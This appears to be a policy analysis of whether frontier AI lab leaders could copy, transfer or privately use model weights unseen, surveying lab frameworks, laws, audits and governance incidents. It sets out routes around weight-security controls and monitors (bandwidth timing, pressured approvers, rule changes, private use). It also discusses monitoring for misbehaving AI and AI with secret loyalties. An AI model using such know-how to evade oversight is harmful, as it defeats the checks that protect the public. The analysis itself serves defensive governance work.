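Anthropic rents much of its computing from other companies, whose staff run the machines that hold its weights. In November 2025 a blog post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that the company had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. That should include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI and supply Anthropic with computing. The post argued that Anthropic probably could not stop these teams.

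Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that the company also applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments, without exception. Critics understood Anthropic to be counting people with authorised access at cloud providers as sophisticated insiders. On that reading, the policy's exclusion of such insiders could cover Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Critics found it odd to call rivals' executives insiders and thought few readers of the policy would have guessed that the term included them.

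The 2025 text partly supports the critics, because the footnote was attached to the words "internal employees" and Nadella is not an Anthropic employee. But the footnote's definition mentions only access, and the 2026 reports keep that definition without the reference to employees. The newer wording fits the company's apparent position better, but it also excludes more people from the promise.

Defining authorisation more exactly could reduce the disagreement. A cloud company may have permission to load the weights onto a new machine but not to use them without logging. Anthropic could then treat unlogged use as a breach, even by someone with authorised access.

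### Where Anthropic names the chief executive

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and describes their scope in its Risk Reports. In the policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

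Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest access should not be much better able to cause a catastrophe once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It considers this level of capability plausible as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects the recommendation to require restrictions on employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO".

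Few companies have said in writing that their own chief executive might be the threat. But these restrictions are meant to stop people from bypassing the rules on how staff use AI, and the passage also mentions unauthorised changes to models. Copying the weights is different, though some of the same controls would make it harder.

Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Its roadmap, updated in October 2026, sets a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic calls such targets public goals, "not hard commitments".

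The policy gives less detail about what happens if the records implicate the chief executive. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy. The policy has no equivalent requirement for reports about the chief executive, but the board receives quarterly updates on all reports of breaches, including unsubstantiated ones.

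### The controls Anthropic lists

In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls on access to model weights. They include two-person authorization for each access request, a block on saving weights outside approved storage, and a requirement that privileged users log in again every hour. A non-binding plan from October 2024 went further in some respects. Anthropic intended to remove all standing high-level access, require a stated reason for each request, and plant fake model weights to catch intruders.

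Another control on the February list caps how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the network limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which would give someone time to notice and stop it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

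The February list doesn't exempt anyone by rank, but Anthropic withheld part of its description of two-person authorization for public safety reasons. By August, according to ai.rud.is, it had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers makes sense, but the redacted caveats could range from technical details to a list of people who don't need a second approval.

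Anthropic lets some staff opt out of one kind of monitoring. In February, an AI supervisor was checking samples of what the company's coding agents did for more than 90% of employees. A "fairly small minority" had opted out, for example because they worked with users' private data. This monitoring checks for misbehaving AI and doesn't protect model weights. The stated reason for opting out concerns employees' work, not their seniority.

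### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading US labs have published less about who can access their weights. The documents below date from 2024 and 2025. Labs revise their policies often, so these commitments may have changed by December 2026.

| Lab | Who may reach weights | Two-person authorization | Limits on outgoing data | Senior leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Staff with approved access | Yes, with a redacted caveat | Yes | Named only in advice to the industry |
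| OpenAI, 2024 | Staff approved under its access rules | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Depends on the RAND level | Only through RAND's level 3 | Only through RAND's higher levels | Not mentioned |
| Meta, 2025 | A core research team, for high-risk models | Not mentioned | A general promise to prevent theft | Left out by implication |
| xAI, 2025 | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

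OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes two controls. Access to storage that holds sensitive weights requires approval from more than one person, and research systems can send data only to approved internet addresses. The paper describes no exemption for executives. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the chief executive, or someone they designate, the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, though the board can reverse it.

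Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends roughly RAND level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Since RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, a model could be dangerous enough to need special security under this framework without needing protection from the company's own staff. The first version, from 2024, was more concrete. At one of its levels, nobody outside the core research team could access the raw weights alone, but Google could grant exceptions for business need. A chief executive could probably show a business need more easily than most.

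Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) limits access to a core research team if a model poses a high risk, and to a small number of experts if the risk is critical. Read literally, this excludes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, unless he counts as a member of the team. The framework doesn't describe how Meta would enforce these limits. The limits also can't protect the weights Meta has already published for many of its models.

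xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stated in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. A dishonest employee is arguably a non-state actor, but xAI didn't specify any control that would stop one.

### The law in California, New York and the European Union

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes labs' voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

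California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so a company can't comply by describing only its defences against hackers. But the law doesn't require any particular control, such as two-person authorisation, or specify who can authorise a transfer. If a company's own rules let the chief executive approve a transfer alone, a copy that the chief executive makes may not count as unauthorised.

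Companies may redact their frameworks to protect security or trade secrets. They must report certain safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Under that provision, a company would not have to report a leader who copied the weights and quietly kept them.

SB 53 deals with leaders most directly in its whistleblowing rules. Large developers must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This means a chief executive doesn't automatically see complaints about themselves, which might let them work out who complained.

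New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required protection against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors, but didn't mention insiders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended text largely follows the wording of California's law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and insiders must be among them. The code lists measures such as:

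- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- regular checks of who has access
- limits on how many people can reach the weights directly
- background checks on staff who have access or could reasonably get it

The code doesn't mention chief executives, but one who could get access to model weights would seem to need a background check too. Passing the check wouldn't prevent them from copying the weights, and the code doesn't require that anyone be able to refuse them access.

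Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show another way that it complies with the act. By signing, Anthropic accepted that its security goal must cover insiders, but its own reports treat the insiders with the most access as out of scope. These positions may be compatible, since the code gives companies some freedom to set the goal. The EU's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, can ask Anthropic how it reconciles them.

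### Outside checks

Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes work less well without a way to verify compliance. Verification is the weakest part of the current rules on weights. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the state doesn't routinely inspect labs for compliance. Signatories to the EU code send the AI Office a detailed framework and a report on each model, so the regulator sees more than the public does.

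Independent auditors examine parts of labs' security. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme with standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. But the company decides which systems the audit covers and doesn't usually publish the full results, so a customer who learns that a lab passed still doesn't know who can copy the weights.

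Outside researchers have looked mostly at subjects other than weight security. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the independent evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's claims about AI that does AI research. METR had much more access than the public has, including a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, but it didn't cover weight security in its review.

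Under Version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if its models cross the threshold for automated research and its public report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that elects most of Anthropic's board, can also request a review at any time. In a full review, outsiders would see nearly everything the public report leaves out, which should include the caveats on the six controls. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but this check doesn't assess how well they worked.

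Most of what is publicly known about incidents also comes from the companies. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took any weights, according to the company's account in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is plausible because the key let people send requests to the models but didn't give them access to the storage that holds the weights. However, no outsider appears to have confirmed the company's claim.

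On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to a voluntary White House accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before they know what the auditors must check.

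The standards could require auditors to test who can access the weights, including whether the people who hired them can, much as financial auditors must test for management override. But an AI auditor whom the chief executive selects, pays and can replace would be in a weaker position than a financial auditor who answers to independent directors. An internal safety team that reports only to the chief executive would be in an even weaker position.

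## Could an AI lab's leader copy or move the weights unseen

Frontier labs' published controls would make it hard for a leader acting alone to copy model weights unnoticed. They offer less protection if the leader gets help, changes the controls beforehand, or uses the model without copying it. No frontier lab appears to have stated publicly that its chief executive can't access the weights, and no outsider appears to have published a test of whether one could.

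The table sets out five routes in general terms. Labs keep most of the details secret, so the last column is partly guesswork.

| Route | Who would have to cooperate | What record would remain | Who would probably read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights personally | Nobody, if the leader has a powerful enough credential; otherwise an approver | Logs of the access and of data leaving | The security team |
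| Ordering staff to copy them | An engineer, and an approver at some labs | The same logs, under the engineer's name | The security team, which may think it routine |
| Changing the rule first | Whoever edits the setting or policy | A record of the change | Other engineers, or the board for a major policy |
| Sending them to a partner under a contract | Lawyers, engineers and the partner's staff | The contract and a transfer log | Lawyers and the partner |
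| Using the model privately | Nobody, if the leader has a login | Logs of requests and computing time | Possibly only an automated monitor |

### Copying the weights alone

A chief executive may have no login for the storage that holds the weights, but a founder or a head of research who still trains models is more likely to have one. At Anthropic, a leader with a login should still need a second person's approval, though that rule has a redacted caveat that could exempt leaders.

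The size of the weights file also makes it harder to copy unseen. A model with one trillion parameters (its learned numbers) takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. If the network limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying the file out takes about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve both times.

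The delay is useful only if somebody checks the traffic before the copy is finished. If a reviewer checks it every Monday, about 76 gigabytes could leave between reviews at 1 megabit per second. That is less than 8% of the file, and the reviewer could still stop the rest. At 100 megabits per second, the whole file could leave days before the next review. Google took about ten months to find Anthony Levandowski's download, and a gap that long would let the whole file leave under either limit.

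A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so labs need separate controls on devices. The leader must not be able to have the limit raised, even temporarily.

### Asking an engineer to do it

A leader without a login could tell an engineer to make the copy. The logs would then show an authorised employee doing what looks like ordinary work. The leader would need a believable reason, such as a backup or a test on new hardware, but one may not be hard to invent at a lab that often moves models between data centres.

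Requiring two approvals provides less protection when both approvers follow the same boss. Suppose each would refuse an improper request half the time. If they decide independently, both approve it in 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5), so at least one refuses in 75%. If they follow the same boss and always decide the same way, the request fails in only 50% of cases, the same as with one approver.

Even 50% is probably too high when the chief executive is asking. If each approver would refuse the chief executive only 10% of the time, two who decide independently would stop 19% of improper requests. If one of them were replaced by somebody who doesn't work for the chief executive and would refuse half the time, they would stop 55%. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the example suggests that an approver's independence from the chief executive matters more than the number of approvers.

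### Changing the rule, or signing a contract

If a leader has the rule changed before copying the weights, the copying doesn't break it, much as Alameda's debts broke no rule in FTX's software. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "change management protocols" among its security measures for weights. These usually require someone to review a system change before it takes effect. They restrain a leader only if the reviewer can reject the change and removing the reviewer also requires review.

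Small changes are the easiest to hide. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders could see that the company had narrowed its promise about insiders, but they would not see an administrator add one name to a list of approved users.

Moving the weights under a contract with a partner leaves the most records. Lawyers draft the contract, engineers arrange the transfer, and the partner's staff receive the file. A chief executive couldn't hide this from everyone, but may not need to, because the transfer would probably be lawful and look normal. Each new contract can also add people who might take the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights are at best as secure as the lab's computing suppliers.

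Some of those suppliers are now shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around its November 2026 public offering, and that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. There is no sign that either company received weights improperly. But with ties this close, a security engineer would have little reason to question another transfer to a supplier.

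### Using the model without moving it

A leader might not need a copy of the weights. Limits on outgoing data and controls on storage don't stop someone from logging in to the lab's own system and giving the model a task.

Labs often have sole access to their strongest models for a while. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public versions. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that many times labs had not deployed safeguards internally.

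The contractors who misused an Anthropic key in 2026 used this route, though they were far from senior. Their access lasted several weeks, The Next Web reports, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes. A chief executive trying out the company's newest model would look much less suspicious than a contractor.

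Large-scale use is harder to hide. Asking a model a few hundred questions takes very little computing power, but running thousands of copies for weeks takes chips that other teams want, and somebody would probably ask who was using them. The leader could respond that the chips were for a confidential project.

Whether anyone would notice depends on how well the lab monitors its own systems. In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had not made public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They assessed whether the monitoring would catch misbehaving AI rather than misbehaving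 executives, but a monitor that misses odd behaviour by a model could easily miss a leader who uses that model in an odd way, since the evidence for both would be in much the same records.

### Unauthorised changes at xAI

The best-documented failures of internal review at a frontier lab concern the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt, the text the company gives it before every conversation, told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved at any point.

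In another incident in May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process, according to the statement VentureBeat published. WSVN noted that xAI did not identify the employee. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its prompts, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

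Neither incident shows that a leader bypassed a control. The February change benefited Musk, but the only account of who was responsible for it comes from a company he controls, and that account clears him. An employee may also act without an order, hoping to please the owner.

The incidents show that one person at xAI could change its main product without effective review, twice in about three months. Changing a few lines of text is far easier than copying a terabyte, so this is weak evidence about whether one person could copy the weights. Copying would also be harder to detect. Users exposed both changes because Grok's answers or its visible instructions were strange, but copying a model doesn't change its answers.

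### Safety approvals at OpenAI

Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, said in a podcast in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, directors could hardly know how well those processes worked.

Keach Hagey gives examples in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models and features before release. In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman didn't mention this at a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's board. One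 director learned of it afterwards from an employee in the hallway.

The Microsoft test is the closest known case to the contract route. Microsoft, a partner that had the model legitimately, skipped an agreed check, and OpenAI's directors found out by chance.

Hagey also reports that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the GPT-4 Turbo model didn't need the joint board's approval. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such advice. If that is accurate, Altman tried to get round a control by claiming the legal department's permission, and failed because Murati checked.

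Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four directors, testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it in a self-deleting message because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

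This evidence has weaknesses. Toner and Sutskever had to justify a dismissal that failed, Musk owns a competitor, and Sutskever said most of his material had come from Murati. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security. The approvals also covered releases, and nobody has accused Altman of taking weights. Still, two former directors separately said the board depended on the chief executive to learn whether staff had followed the company's safety rules.

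### Who could stop a founder

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements of the large labs for limiting its leaders' power. Lichtenberg (2026) describes them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, drawing on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class F, one share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including directors the trust doesn't choose |
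| Class T, one share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| Class A | The public, and the co-founders personally | The other 49.9%, however many shares exist |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

If every Class A shareholder opposed the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Public investors therefore can't remove a chief executive whom the founders support.

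Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't use the Class F share alone. He would presumably need three of the other six co-founders to vote with him, and one of those six is his sister, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. If most of the seven can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same way as the public's. Misconduct serious enough to divide the founders could therefore give outside shareholders real influence. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

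The trust is a stronger check, because the directors it elects don't owe their seats to Amodei. Its trustees aren't allowed to own Anthropic stock directly. They include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One of the five trustee seats is empty. The trust's powers have no end date, though they can be amended. But the trustees don't work at the lab, and they have to hear about a problem before they can act.

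Anthropic also planned to give employees a special class of shares with tie-breaking votes on some issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Employees are the most likely to witness any misuse, so giving them a formal vote could be valuable, but a tie-breaking vote on certain corporate matters is much weaker than the power to investigate the chief executive.

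Other leaders face fewer formal limits. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, but when it took on that role in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards.

A board's formal power to dismiss a leader may not be enough. OpenAI's directors were legally entitled to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and he owned no shares in the company. But almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. A board that catches a popular founder misusing the weights may face the same threat. It would have a better chance of succeeding if it could tell the staff exactly what the founder had done, which OpenAI's directors did not do.

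### Are leaders the main danger?

People who worry about AI and the concentration of power tend to see leaders as a central threat. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. In the past, anyone seizing power needed soldiers, officials and other workers, some of whom could refuse. AI that can do their jobs removes that check. The report identifies three dangers: AI workers that are loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties built in, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest models. The head of a lab is unusually well placed to exploit all three, and none requires moving the weights out of the building.

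*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a related concern. If a lab's AI speeds up its own research, the lab could pull far ahead of everyone else and gain power without detection or constraint. The paper acknowledges that there is little public information about how labs use their models internally.

Amodei accepts part of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward to say. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to do certain things, such as letting individuals use large amounts of computing in unaccountable ways. That promise would directly address private use by a leader. However, in a later statement on Anthropic's website about openly published models, he called authoritarian governments his primary concern.

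Security specialists mostly worry about outsiders. *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the report on securing weights. He discusses foreign intelligence agencies that spend years finding unknown software flaws, and that bribe, deceive or threaten employees. In his main example, a chief executive who is trying to protect the weights gives 50 people full access and is 98% sure that each would never leak. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not.

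By this calculation, adding a chief executive who is as trustworthy as the other 50 people with access raises the chance of a leak only from 63.6% to 64.3%. If the lab has limited time, it should spend it on reducing the number of other people with access.

But the calculation assumes that people act independently, and that assumption fails for a leader. An engineer who turns dishonest still faces the approvers, the logs and the security team, while a dishonest chief executive can affect all of them at once. Outsiders also have a reason to target leaders. Nevo mentions Kim Philby, who became a senior British intelligence officer after the Soviet Union recruited him as a student. A state could also threaten a chief executive's family, which would give an outside attacker the use of an insider's authority.

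Outsiders are probably more likely than leaders to steal the weights, if only because there are so many of them and several are very capable. Leaders seem to be the greater concern for private use of the model, which doesn't require them to steal anything. Some of the same defences apply to both groups. Nevo suggests arranging access so that no single person or small group could take the weights, which would also stop a chief executive, provided they couldn't undo the arrangement.

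### Proposed remedies

Someone the leader can't dismiss, such as an outside director or a trustee's appointee, could hold one of the approvals needed to move a complete copy of the weights. The 55% in the earlier example came from one such person. An outsider who had to approve dozens of routine requests a day would soon approve them all without looking, so this works best for rare events, such as a transfer to a new partner or any request from a senior executive. The outsider would also need enough technical help to recognise a false explanation.

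If others hold a copy of the logs that the leader can't alter, that copy need not contain anyone's conversations with a model. A record of who used which model, for how long and on how many chips would be enough to reveal unexplained heavy use. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs tell regulators how many people have each level of access and how the company monitors them, in a confidential annex because a public version could help a malicious insider. A regulator with this summary could ask questions, but it would still depend on the company's own figures.

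Stix and colleagues propose tiered access to the most advanced models, based on need. They also propose one body to oversee decisions about internal use and a separate team to enforce the rules. The enforcement team would know the systems well, but if the chief executive appoints its members, it would have the same weakness as any security team.

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, METR has too few staff, and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Similar ties might require an accountant to decline an audit.

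These objections are strong, but METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions. For its November review of automated research, METR had far more access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. It also concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July, which the company can't have welcomed. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but it would now have to do so publicly. If the agreement covers it, an embedded evaluator could check a leader's access to weights in an afternoon.

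**Whistleblower channels.** Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that when somebody betrays an organisation, colleagues usually suspect it, so much depends on whether they report it. California now requires the largest developers to provide anonymous reporting channels. Staff also need to be free to use them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to their shares, and the company dropped the threat after the press reported it.

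A reporting channel works only if someone witnesses the act. A leader who orders a copy, changes a setting or signs a contract creates at least one witness, but a leader who only logs in and uses the model may create none. In that case, others could find out only from the log.
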